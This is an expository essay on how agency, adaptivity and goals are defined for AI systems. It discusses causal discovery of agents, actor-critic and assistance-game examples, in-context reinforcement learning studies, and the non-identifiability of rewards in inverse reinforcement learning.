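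Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram if the system meets five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and the utilities they affect belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each. An agent's decisions and utilities don't fall into separate groups.
2. Every agent chooses optimally in every situation, whatever changes the experimenter makes to the mechanisms.
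3. If several policies are equally good, the agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order of preference.
4. Terminal edges run only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

A mouse that acts from habit can fail the requirement about ties. Suppose it keeps changing its policy to favour the side with the cheese even after the experimenter has made its choice irrelevant. The arrow from q then remains after a cut that should have removed it. By the procedure's test, the policy wasn't responding to the choice's effects, so the choice doesn't count as a decision, even though the mouse adapts well when its choice matters.

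Optimal choice is also a demanding assumption for a learning program. With p = 0.51 and q = 0.9, going right gives the mouse a 50.8 percent chance of success and going left gives it 49.2 percent. The program would need thousands of trials of each move to tell the difference reliably. The procedure can still find the mouse's decision, because one large change in p or q is enough to reveal the arrow. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions for detecting a decision. The model must include the utility or a variable through which the decision affects it, that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and there must be changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. If only these conditions hold, the procedure may also report agents that aren't there.

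The theorem assumes a system that contains decisions and utilities, and shows that the procedure finds them. The fourth assumption rules out other sources of this pattern of arrows, so the theorem doesn't show that everything with the pattern should be called an agent, and someone could accept the proof but reject the definition.

### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement-learning programs have two parts that learn together. The actor picks actions, and the critic estimates how good they are. In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version, the critic produces a list Q with a predicted reward for each action. The actor picks an action A, which leads to a state S and then to a reward R. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action:

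Y = Q(A)

The critic's utility is highest when that prediction matches the reward:

W = −(R − Y)²

For instance, suppose that action *a* leads to a reward of 3 and action *b* to a reward of 5. A well-trained critic predicts (3, 5), and the actor picks *b*. Then the environment changes so that *a* leads to a reward of 8. If the experimenter holds the critic at (3, 5), the actor keeps picking *b*, because its utility depends on the prediction, not the reward. If the critic is free to learn and the actor still occasionally tries *a*, the predictions become (8, 5) and the actor switches to *a*.

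Arrows therefore run from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy and from the critic's policy to the actor's, but not directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's policy. Terminal edges connect Y to the actor and W to the critic. The procedure finds two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility.

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a problem with a different graph of the same system, one that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the environment. This graph misleads anyone who uses it to work out the system's incentives, though it looks reasonable because the actor takes the actions the critic scores highest.

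Everitt and colleagues had developed a way to find an agent's incentives from its influence diagram. A program playing Pong, for example, has an incentive to steer the ball to where its opponent can't reach it. In the version that Kenton and colleagues use, a single agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. In the faulty graph, the critic's list affects W only through Y, so the state and the reward lie off the path. An analyst would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either, even though the actor and critic together moved to action a once it led to more reward.

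A third graph leaves out the predictions and the error and keeps only the action, the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider it accurate but less detailed.

| Graph | Variables | Agents | Incentive to influence state and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | A, Q, S, R, Y, W | Actor and critic | The single-agent method doesn't apply |
| Faulty | A, Q, S, R, Y, W | Critic only | None, which is wrong |
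| Coarse-grained | A, S, R | One, with the reward as its utility | Yes |

The fine-grained graph is correct and contains the most information, but it doesn't help answer this question until someone develops a method for several agents. Kenton and colleagues say such a method should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

They gave no argument for why the coarse-grained graph is legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points this out and supplies an argument using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully captures a more detailed one. In the example above, once the critic has learned the new rewards and the actor has adjusted in turn, the pair behaves as a single agent maximising the reward would. According to the paper, this justifies treating the two parts as a collective agent, even though neither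 part maximises the reward.

They also prove that non-trivial agency cannot emerge at a higher level of abstraction, provided that the abstraction is valid. The word "non-trivial" is needed because any behaviour is optimal for a utility that never changes, so every variable is trivially an agent. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A coarser description can merge an actor and a critic into one agent, but it can't produce an agent from parts that contain none.

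The details of the algorithm matter as well. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, derives graphs from the way a system learns and applies the method to the one-step actor-critic algorithm in Sutton and Barto's textbook. There the critic estimates the value of states, and both parts learn from the same error signal:

δ = R + γv(S′) − v(S)

If γ is 0.9, the reward is 2, and the critic's estimates are 5 for the old state and 4 for the new one, then δ is 2 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = 0.6. The result was better than the critic had estimated, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action and the critic raises its estimate for the old state. Ånestrand describes the actor as maximising δ and the critic as bringing it closer to zero. Since δ contains the actual reward, the environment's mechanisms affect the actor's policy directly, which they don't do in Kenton and colleagues'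 version. This difference comes from how the two programs learn, not from the observer's frame.

### A human and a robot with one utility

The procedure also merges agents when it shouldn't. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. Suppose the human wants tea, and the robot has to work this out from which cupboard the human opens. The human and the robot each make two decisions and have the same utility, which is how well things turn out for the human.

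Terminal edges run from this one utility to all four decisions, so the procedure assigns all four to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and attribute it to the game violating their first assumption, since two agents share a connected group.

Accepting a graph that treats the actor and critic as one agent is consistent with objecting to the merged assistance game. The coarse-grained actor-critic graph leaves out the separate parts and describes only what they do together, but the merged game keeps all four decisions and gives them to one decision maker. That decision maker knows the preferences when it is the human's turn and has forgotten them when it is the robot's.

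Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible fix based on the circular dependence between the human's and the robot's policies. How the human should signal depends on how the robot interprets signals, and how the robot should interpret them depends on how the human signals. An agent that remembers everything it knew and did has no such circle among its own policies, so finding one could indicate that there are two agents. The paper leaves the details to future work.

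Their first assumption can also fail in a way that makes the procedure miss an agent. Suppose a manager picks a bonus scheme each month, head office pays for it, and the manager benefits only from how hard a worker works. The worker has to decide how hard to work before seeing that month's scheme, but has learned what the manager usually picks. The manager's choice in any one month doesn't affect the manager's own utility, but the manager's policy does, because the worker adapts to it. In such a game, the procedure identifies the worker's decision but labels the manager's choice a chance variable.

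### When the observer changes the variables

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the model includes: "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent." Their example is a thermometer that is built from a blueprint and may give an incorrect reading.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of the reading | Blueprint | Correctness of the reading |
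| Thermometer, correctness of the reading | Thermometer | Correctness of the reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If the designer learned that people were going to measure temperature on a different scale, they would draw a different blueprint and the factory would make a different thermometer. In a model without the blueprint, only the change in the thermometer appears, so the thermometer is labelled a "decision". This is consistent with the larger model because the thermometer's mechanism there is the rule for turning blueprints into thermometers, which stays the same, whereas in the smaller model it is which thermometers get made.

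All three models contain an agent, so they show only a shift in labels. Abel and colleagues' premise requires one plausible choice of variables to identify an agent and another to rule it out. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the closer example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn when the grass needs it. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may still have agency relative to one that includes where he walks in his garden.

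The sprinkler model probably doesn't rule out an agent. It shows that Mr Jones can't affect the grass by turning on the sprinkler, which is true in every frame, but it contains no information about his walking. Similarly, if a modeller included the mouse's choice but left out its position and the cheese, the procedure would find no agent, because the model would lack everything the mouse was choosing for. Kenton and colleagues' conditions for detecting a decision already require the model to include some of those variables.

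This suggests a frame-independent definition, in which a system is an agent if it passes the test under at least one well-formed set of variables. Mr Jones and the mouse would then be agents however badly somebody had modelled them. Supporters of frame-dependence could reply that this definition is too broad, because including a thing's designer among the variables might make almost any manufactured object an agent. They could also say that deciding which variables belong to the system still requires choosing a boundary.

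Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables narrows the options somewhat. It must be clear how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. A variable's values must cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable may logically rule out a value of another. For example, a model of the mouse shouldn't have one variable for its square and another for whether it is on the right. But the thermometer models all seem to satisfy these rules.

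Once the variables are fixed, the observer has much less freedom. The faulty actor-critic graph and the correct one contain the same six variables, and an experiment can decide between them. When the experimenter changes the critic's predictions from (3, 5) to (8, 5) and holds everything else fixed, the actor's policy changes from b to a. If the action then stops affecting Y, the actor gains nothing by changing its policy. Drawing the actor as an ordinary part of the environment is therefore a mistake about the system. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) include the set of variables as a condition in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, where they say their method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

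A content recommender is a more practical example. An earlier proposal was to train it on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of on actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing what the user thinks. The influence diagram seems to show no such incentive, but if the engineers fitted the user model to past clicks, the way people's opinions shift in response to recommendations affects the predictions and, through them, the system's policy. This may not happen if they built the user model another way. Two people could therefore draw the same ordinary diagram and disagree about whether the system is safe. The mechanised model shows what they disagree about, and they could settle it by changing how users react and checking whether the policy changes.

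### Labelling the mechanisms by hand

Experiments cannot settle everything, because the procedure requires someone to specify first which variables are mechanisms and which are ordinary variables. In earlier work on reinforcement-learning programs whose actions a human can override, Langlois and Everitt drew the program's policy as an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues treat it as a mechanism and say that the earlier drawing caused some confusion. A game with many rounds suggests a natural division, in which ordinary variables take new values every round and mechanisms describe what persists between rounds, but few systems outside a laboratory have clearly separated rounds.

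Ånestrand shows that the division between mechanisms and ordinary variables can change how many agents there are. In a system with two learning programs whose policies both adapt, the modeller can treat both policies as mechanisms. There may then be a stable outcome in which both programs have finished learning, and the model contains two agents. If the modeller instead treats one program's policy as an ordinary variable, there may be outcomes in which that program keeps changing while the other settles. In that case, Ånestrand says, only the settled program is an agent, and the one still changing is better modelled as part of the environment.

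This example supports Abel and colleagues' premise better than the thermometer or the sprinkler does. The second program is an agent under one description and part of the environment under the other, even though both descriptions include its policy. Kenton and colleagues' experiments can't determine which division into mechanisms and ordinary variables is right, because an experimenter needs to know what the mechanisms are before intervening on them. Ånestrand says that finding all the agents that could arise requires considering every such division.

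## Whether training is part of the system

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room falls below 20 degrees. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on, and the heater stays on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent is whether it would change its policy if its actions had a different effect. The thermostat would not, so they conclude that it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test.

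The same reasoning applies to reinforcement-learning systems. Most trained policies are frozen, so they would adapt to a changed environment only if someone retrained them in it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but say that the trained policy in general is not one. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, though they grant that having to consider that process may seem inconvenient.

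These verdicts are about different systems, so they don't contradict each other. The observer can draw a boundary in time around the policy as it runs today, or around the whole period in which rewards shaped it. The comparison with the thermostat is also a bit loose. Somebody has to notice the new heater and redesign the thermostat, so one could say the designers are the only agents. But a training program responds to its rewards even if nobody notices what has changed, although a person may have to restart it.

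### Swapping the controls

A small example shows the difference. The mouse is again in the middle of three squares, but there is no ice and the cheese is always on the right. In each round, a program picks "left" or "right", the mouse moves one square, and the program earns 1 point if the mouse finds the cheese. The mouse then goes back to the middle. An episode lasts ten rounds. After long training, the program learns to pick "right". Then someone swaps the controls, so that "right" moves the mouse left and "left" moves it right.

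A frozen policy keeps picking "right" and earns nothing from then on.

Now suppose training continues. The program keeps an estimate of the reward for each move. After every round, it updates the estimate for the move it made, shifting it a tenth of the way toward the reward it received. It picks the move with the higher estimate, except in every tenth round, when it tries the other one. Before the swap, its estimates are 1 for "right" and 0 for "left".

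1. In rounds 1 to 9 after the swap, it picks "right" and fails. Each failure multiplies the estimate for "right" by 0.9, which brings it down to about 0.39.
2. In round 10, it tries "left" and finds the cheese. The estimate for "left" rises to 0.1.
3. Nine more failures bring the estimate for "right" down to about 0.15.
4. In round 20, a second success with "left" raises that estimate to 0.19, and from round 21 the program prefers "left".

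Without the occasional tries, the estimate for "right" would shrink toward 0 but never fall below the estimate of 0 for "left", so the program would never switch to "left". Even a system that is still training can therefore fail to adapt.

The third system is a frozen recurrent policy, a network with a memory that carries information from one round to the next. It receives its previous move and reward as inputs. Its engineers swapped the controls in a random half of its training episodes, and it learned to start with "right" and change to "left" if there was no cheese. Its memory clears after each episode.

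| System | Points in the first episode after the swap | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same policy, training continues | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Frozen recurrent policy | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The recurrent policy adapts fastest, even though it is no longer being trained. It makes the same wrong first move in every episode because it can't remember the previous episode. Its ability to adapt also depends on its training, because learning to adapt would not have helped a network trained only with the normal controls.

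Kenton and colleagues qualify their verdict on frozen policies with "in general," which leaves room for such a case. But whether the recurrent policy passes their test seems to depend on what counts as one game. If each round is a game, the policy passes, because its rule for the next game changes after the first failure. If the whole episode is one game, the policy is a rule for choosing each move from earlier results, and it fails because that rule is the same before and after the swap.

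### What counts as a change

Abel and colleagues treat adaptivity as a matter of whether, and how much, a system's inputs influence its outputs. Their reference frame includes a choice of which changes in output matter. The frozen table for the mouse in the three-by-three grid is adaptive if any change in output counts, because it moves the mouse up on some squares and right on others. It isn't adaptive if only a change in the map from squares to moves counts, because it always gives the same move on the same square.

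Applying several such standards to the systems above gives different answers:

| What counts as adapting | Frozen table | Program still in training | Frozen recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A change in the move made on the same square | No | Yes | Yes |
| A change in the parameters | No | Yes | No |
| A change in the rule that maps the whole history to a move | No | No | No |

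The learning method and the starting estimates together form one fixed rule that determines what the program will do after any series of moves and rewards. The last row therefore holds even while the program is still learning.

Abel and colleagues quote a paper from 1963, *On the Definition of Adaptivity*, in which Lotfi Zadeh wrote that "every system is adaptive with respect to [something]". For him, the useful question was what a system is adaptive to. They also rely on a theorem from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. That paper treats an agent λ as any function that takes a history h of actions and observations and gives probabilities for the next action. A basis is any non-empty set of such functions. A learning rule σ picks one member of the basis for each history. The basis generates the agent if some learning rule satisfies

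λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history h that can occur when the agent acts in a given environment. In other words, the agent behaves as if it were switching between members of the basis. Theorem 3.1 says that for any agent and any environment, there are infinitely many bases that generate the agent without containing it.

For the thermostat, one such basis contains two functions, "always on" and "always off". The thermostat behaves as if it chose "always on" whenever the room was cold and "always off" whenever it was warm. It never settles on either function as long as the temperature keeps crossing 20 degrees. The paper calls an agent that never settles a continual learning agent relative to the basis, so an ordinary thermostat is a continual learning agent relative to this one.

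The 2025 argument requires both Theorem 3.1 and the part of Theorem 4.3 showing that an agent that belongs to a basis has already reached it. If the basis contains every rule of the form "turn on below some temperature", the thermostat belongs to it and does not need to search.

The theorem also covers systems that respond to nothing. Suppose a broken thermostat is always on. Take a basis with one function that is on in even minutes and off in odd ones, and another that does the reverse. Switching between them every minute produces "always on", so the broken thermostat is a continual learner too. But its inputs don't influence its outputs, whatever the basis, so it isn't adaptive in the sense that Abel and colleagues started from. Their premise about adaptivity covers "many" systems, while Zadeh's remark covers every system, and the weaker claim seems right.

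The two papers also differ somewhat on how free the choice is. The 2025 paper calls the commitments in a reference frame arbitrary. In 2023, Abel and colleagues conjectured that any definition of continual learning must rest on an arbitrary reference object, but argued that in practice the basis is not arbitrary. When engineers choose a neural network, each setting of its weights is a member of the basis, and memory and computing power limit how large the network can be. The training method is the rule that moves from one setting to the next. By this standard, a network is searching during training but not when its weights are frozen, as most people in the field would say.

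The 2023 paper includes an experiment in which this distinction matters. A program moves through a grid that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the version changes, and the program receives no signal when it does. The experiment compared two forms of Q-learning, one that kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate and one that gradually reduced the rate to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the program that kept learning earned more, whether or not one describes the other as still "adaptive" at the end.

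### Learning without changing the weights

The recurrent mouse is a toy version of meta-reinforcement learning, a line of research that *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) traces back to two papers from 2016. One of them, by Yan Duan and colleagues, is subtitled "Fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow part is ordinary training on many different tasks, which changes the network's weights. The fast part happens afterwards, when the network uses its recent experience to improve at a new task.

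In 2023, Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced the name "in-context reinforcement learning". *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for agents that solve new tasks without updating any parameters, by conditioning on extra context such as their past actions and observations. Laskin's team trained a network on bandit problems and then gave it new ones in which the best arms were the opposite of those in training. It still improved as its record of attempts grew, so it hadn't simply memorised the good arms.

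Those researchers trained their networks to learn in this way. It is less clear whether an ordinary language model also learns this way when its prompt contains its earlier attempts and their scores. Song and colleagues say it does. In their main experiment, GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, the same model, with a different prompt, rated every step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The next prompt contained all earlier attempts with these ratings. The instructions alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best answer in light of the highest-scoring attempts.

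After 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, the model had found a correct answer at least once for 90 percent of them. With 50 independent attempts, the figure was 49 percent, and two methods in which the model criticised itself in words reached 47 and 44 percent. To test whether part of the gain came simply from asking for new answers, the researchers asked for a different answer every time and left out the ratings. The model did much worse, and it also did worse when they set all the rewards to zero. They call their evidence a "duck test" because they reason that the model's behaviour looks like reinforcement learning, so it probably is reinforcement learning.

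In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by changing the rewards. Most of their tasks were programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed. In one experiment, a model made 50 attempts at each problem, with earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt. The researchers compared true rewards, flipped rewards (so that the worst attempts had the highest scores), random rewards and no rewards. The model improved on its unaided performance by similar amounts in all four conditions, and did only slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones.

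In a second experiment, six models received the same five earlier attempts in every condition, and only the rewards varied. This produced 360 problem-model pairs.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over working without earlier attempts | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but flipped or random rewards did at least as well as true ones | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, with true rewards better than both | 14 | 3.9% |

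The middle row includes ties, so this count somewhat understates the effect of rewards on problems where every condition did equally well. The researchers also tested whether a nine-billion-parameter model copied earlier attempts. When they showed it ten attempts without rewards, the share of its answers that matched one of them rose from 16.3 to 34.3 percent. The model reproduced the worst attempt 0.7 percent of the time if it had not seen it, 3.1 percent if it had, and 2.5 percent if the attempt came with its true low score. Including the score therefore reduced copying of the worst attempt, but the model was still more likely to reproduce it than if it had not seen it.

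Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate of copying it from 3.0 to 13.2 percent, a much bigger effect than any change of reward had. Scrambling the order of lines in the earlier programs barely changed the average score, while showing the models attempts at an unrelated problem roughly halved it. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate what is in the prompt.

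The two teams used different models and measured different things. In Song's main result, a problem counts as solved if any attempt was right, which favours variety, while Kwon's team looked at the average score. Kwon's team didn't test very large models or models trained specifically to learn in context, so their results don't rule out that some frozen language models can learn from rewards. But they show that improvement over repeated attempts is weak evidence of such learning, because the same improvement appeared when the rewards were wrong.

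This matters for the dispute about adaptivity. All of these models adapt if any change in behaviour counts, but most barely adapt if the change has to follow the consequences of earlier actions, because the reward is their only information about those consequences. Kenton and colleagues' test requires this second kind of change. The observer chooses which kind to look for, but the result of an experiment that flips the rewards doesn't depend on the observer.

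The agent-environment boundary also matters here. The scaffold stores the earlier attempts and puts them into the prompt. It is the software around a language model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. If the boundary goes around the model alone, a frozen model is a fixed map from prompts to text, which gives different answers to different prompts. If the boundary includes the scaffold, the stored attempts are part of the system's own state, which changes with experience.

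### Whether to call a policy an agent

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* (2023), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner advised people to stop calling the product of training an "agent". He preferred "policy", which he considered neutral. He wanted to find out whether trained networks plan and pursue goals, and thought that calling them agents presupposed the answer. He compared this to a detective calling one of the suspects "criminal" before the investigation. He would be happy to call a network's computation agentic if someone found that it searched ahead for ways to reach an internally represented goal.

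Turner pointed out that researchers were already calling policies agents in 1995, before deep learning, so the word can't reflect any discovery about what reinforcement learning does to large networks. He considered several reasons to think that reinforcement learning does produce agents. People use it successfully for games and robots, it can reinforce behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, and the policy's present behaviour affects its future training data. He thought none of these was strong evidence. He gave some weight to animal brains seeming to do something similar, and leaned toward the view that reinforcement learning organises abilities from earlier training around the pursuit of goals.

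A reviewer of Turner's post replied that Turner had a valid point but took it too far and hardly discussed what an agent is. The reviewer offered two definitions. Under the first, an agent learns models of its environment, uses them to plan toward a goal, and carries out the plans. Under the second, an agent pursues a goal effectively in an unknown environment, so it must do well in many different ones. The training process plausibly counts as an agent under both definitions, at least if its learning algorithm copes well with new conditions. A frozen policy may not, because it can become useless outside the environment it was trained in. The reviewer thinks that whether a policy is an agent by itself depends on whether it can do reinforcement learning in context.

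Turner and the reviewer agree more than the reviewer's verdict suggests. Neither would call a policy an agent just because reinforcement learning produced it. The reviewer's main complaint is that agency and reinforcement learning are more closely linked than Turner implies. This is fair if "reinforcement learning" means the training process, but Turner was writing about the networks it produces.

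Their standards can still give different answers about one system. A frozen chess program that searches ahead using a built-in copy of the rules plans toward a goal, so it would probably satisfy Turner. But if someone changed how the knight moves without updating the program's copy of the rules, it would keep planning for the old game, so it would fail both the reviewer's second definition and Kenton and colleagues' test. Turner's recommendation is useful here because "policy" leaves these questions open. But people also need a word for the whole program, including the search, and using "policy" for that is slightly confusing because such chess programs often contain a part called the policy network.

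### Explaining the policy or its origin

If the training process has the goal, it isn't clear how much that goal explains about a policy that has left training. The thermostat's designers wanted warm rooms, which explains why they connected "cold" to "on". But once someone has rewired the heater, a person who knows only the designers' goal would wrongly expect a warm room, while a person who knows the wiring would expect a cold one. Similarly, "the training process favoured reaching the cheese" predicts the frozen mouse's moves only until someone swaps the controls, whereas "it always picks 'right'" predicts them both before and after the swap.

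Strictly speaking, the goal of training explains only how the policy came about. A frozen policy's parameters and current input determine what it will do, or the probability of each action, so the history of training would not help anyone who fully knew them to predict its behavior. Two networks with the same parameters would behave identically even if one was trained and the other arose by chance.

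But people rarely know the parameters in a form they can use. A large network has billions of them, and the training goal is often the best available guide to how it will behave in untried situations. It is a good guide as long as those situations resemble training, and a later section covers what can happen when they don't. Unlike the parameters, the training goal also explains why the mouse has the rule of going right and not some other rule. It has this rule because going right used to lead to cheese.

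The case is different if training continues after deployment. Suppose a company retrains its content recommender every week on the previous week's clicks. On any one day, the policy is fixed, and its parameters explain what it recommends. Over a year, the company could change what users click on and see the recommendations change in response. Someone predicting the system's behaviour next spring would do better to look at what the retraining rewards than to study this week's parameters, which will have been replaced by then.

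## Whether the system has a goal

An agent must have a goal, and Abel and colleagues think this condition is too easy to meet. Their example is a broken thermostat that outputs "20 degrees" whatever happens in the room. An observer can say that its goal is to output 20 degrees, which it always achieves. An observer can also say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. These are as-if goals, which fit a system's behaviour whether or not anything inside the system represents them. Their reference frame therefore includes a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, though they call the choice of principle arbitrary.

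Their argument draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy and tries to work out the reward behind it. Stuart Russell described a basic difficulty in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng analysed it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. If the reward is always 0, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal. A reward of zero therefore fits a mouse that runs to its cheese, a mouse that runs in circles and the broken thermostat.

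Different rewards can also fit the same behavior. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. If the cheese is always in the top right corner, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner fit the mouse's behavior equally well.

Doubling the reward does not change the goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare it to rewording a sentence, because two reward functions can mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. The cheese and the corner are different goals, and an observer can tell them apart by watching the mouse in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

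To rule out the zero reward, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A zero reward gives a margin of 0, so a reward for cheese scores higher. Another common approach assumes the agent picks better actions more often, but not always. For example, suppose the odds of going right instead of left are e^d to 1, where d is how much more valuable going right is. A mouse that goes right 73 percent of the time then values going right 1 point more than going left. With a reward of zero, it would go each way half the time.

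Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. They offer a solution for agents with this kind of randomness, but it requires knowing how noisy the agent is. If the mouse were twice as noisy, the same 73 percent would mean a difference of 2 points.

### A boundary inside the agent

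All of this assumes that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They split a policy into a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that turns a reward into a policy:

π = p(R)

The planner turns a reward into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy.

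Take the mouse in the three-by-three grid, which always follows a shortest route to the cheese. At least five pairs produce this policy:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 10 for reaching the cheese | Picks the route with the highest return |
| −10 for reaching the cheese | Picks the route with the lowest return |
| 0 for everything | Returns this policy whatever the reward is |
| 1 for each move that this policy makes, 0 for other moves | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
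| −1 for each move that this policy makes, 0 for other moves | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |

Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't show whether it loves or hates cheese. If someone moves the cheese, a mouse that loves cheese and plans well will follow it, but so will a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses the action it considers worst.

Preferring the simplest pair, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out useless pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any program that outputs a fitting planner and reward can be changed, with a few extra lines, to compute the policy they produce and output a different pair: the zero reward and a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. The program for this useless pair is therefore never much longer than the program for the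 simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so describing the system as a cheese-hater is about as simple as describing it as a cheese-lover.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for humans, the sensible pair is longer than the useless ones because it has to describe human irrationality in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about length as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

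That conjecture is less convincing for a trained program. A mouse that nearly always takes the shortest route has few biases to describe, so "wants cheese and plans well" may be about as short as any other description. The shortest program for the zero-reward pair might even compute a route to the cheese, so the goal would still be there, but in the planner. The sign-reversed pair is a more serious problem, because simplicity gives no reason to reject it for a program either.

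The split between planner and reward is a second boundary, inside the agent. Moving it can change the goal from reaching the cheese to avoiding it, even when the policy and the agent-environment boundary stay the same. During training, this inner boundary has an obvious place because a programmer wrote the reward as separate code. A frozen policy has no such code attached, so an observer who divides it into a goal and a way of pursuing that goal must assume something about one of the two.

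Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They suggest that people share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One such assumption is that failing to get something doesn't prove you didn't want it.

### Goals that come with beliefs

Other researchers accept that goals belong to a description of a system, and ask which descriptions are consistent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it as solving a partially observable MDP. The system is a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. The interpretation adds an imagined world with hidden states, a reward, and a belief for each internal state of the machine. It has to meet two conditions:

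1. After each input, the machine's new state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, would give.
2. The machine's output must be the best action, given that belief and the reward.

In their worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. If the number is 0, one input changes it to 0.25 and the other to about 0.67, as Bayes' rule requires in a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is higher, which is the optimal policy for Sondik's problem.

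The beliefs have to be consistent but not necessarily true. The reward doesn't have to exist physically, and the machine never receives it. So a working thermostat can be interpreted in more than one way. In the ordinary interpretation, "cold" means the room is cold, and turning the heater on is the right response. In another, "cold" means a lighthouse lamp has gone out, and "on" relights it. There is no lighthouse, but the thermostat updates and acts just as it should if there were one.

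Biehl and Virgo ask only whether an interpretation is consistent with the system's physical workings, whereas Dennett asked how well it predicts the system's behavior. Their test is strict in one respect, since a machine that only approximates Bayes' rule fails it.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute goals to a system using only its outward behaviour. They describe a goal as making an event called "success" happen at least once. An interpretation pairs an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in with a rule for when success occurs. The interpretation fits the system if no other policy would have a higher chance of success in that environment.

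They show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, in an imagined world where success never happens, every policy has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. A reward that is always zero similarly makes every policy optimal.

McGregor and colleagues prove that a system's behaviour can be interpreted as the only optimal policy if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history. They imagine a world in which any other behaviour lowers the chance of success. Suppose the broken thermostat believes that each output of "20 degrees" has a 50 percent chance of bringing success, but that a single different output would rule out success from then on. If it keeps outputting 20, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it first output something else at the tenth step, it would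 have had only nine chances to succeed, with a total probability of 1 − 0.5⁹, or about 0.998. Outputting 20 forever is therefore the only optimal policy.

A thermostat that flips a coin to choose its actions can't be uniquely optimal, because if a mixture of several fixed policies is optimal, each of those policies is optimal too. This may not hold if the system has limited memory, since the best policy is then sometimes random.

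McGregor and colleagues pair a goal with a believed environment because the same behaviour can fit different combinations of the two. A mouse that goes right may want cheese and believe it is on the right, or want to avoid cheese and believe it is on the left. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is known, which fixes the beliefs in advance.

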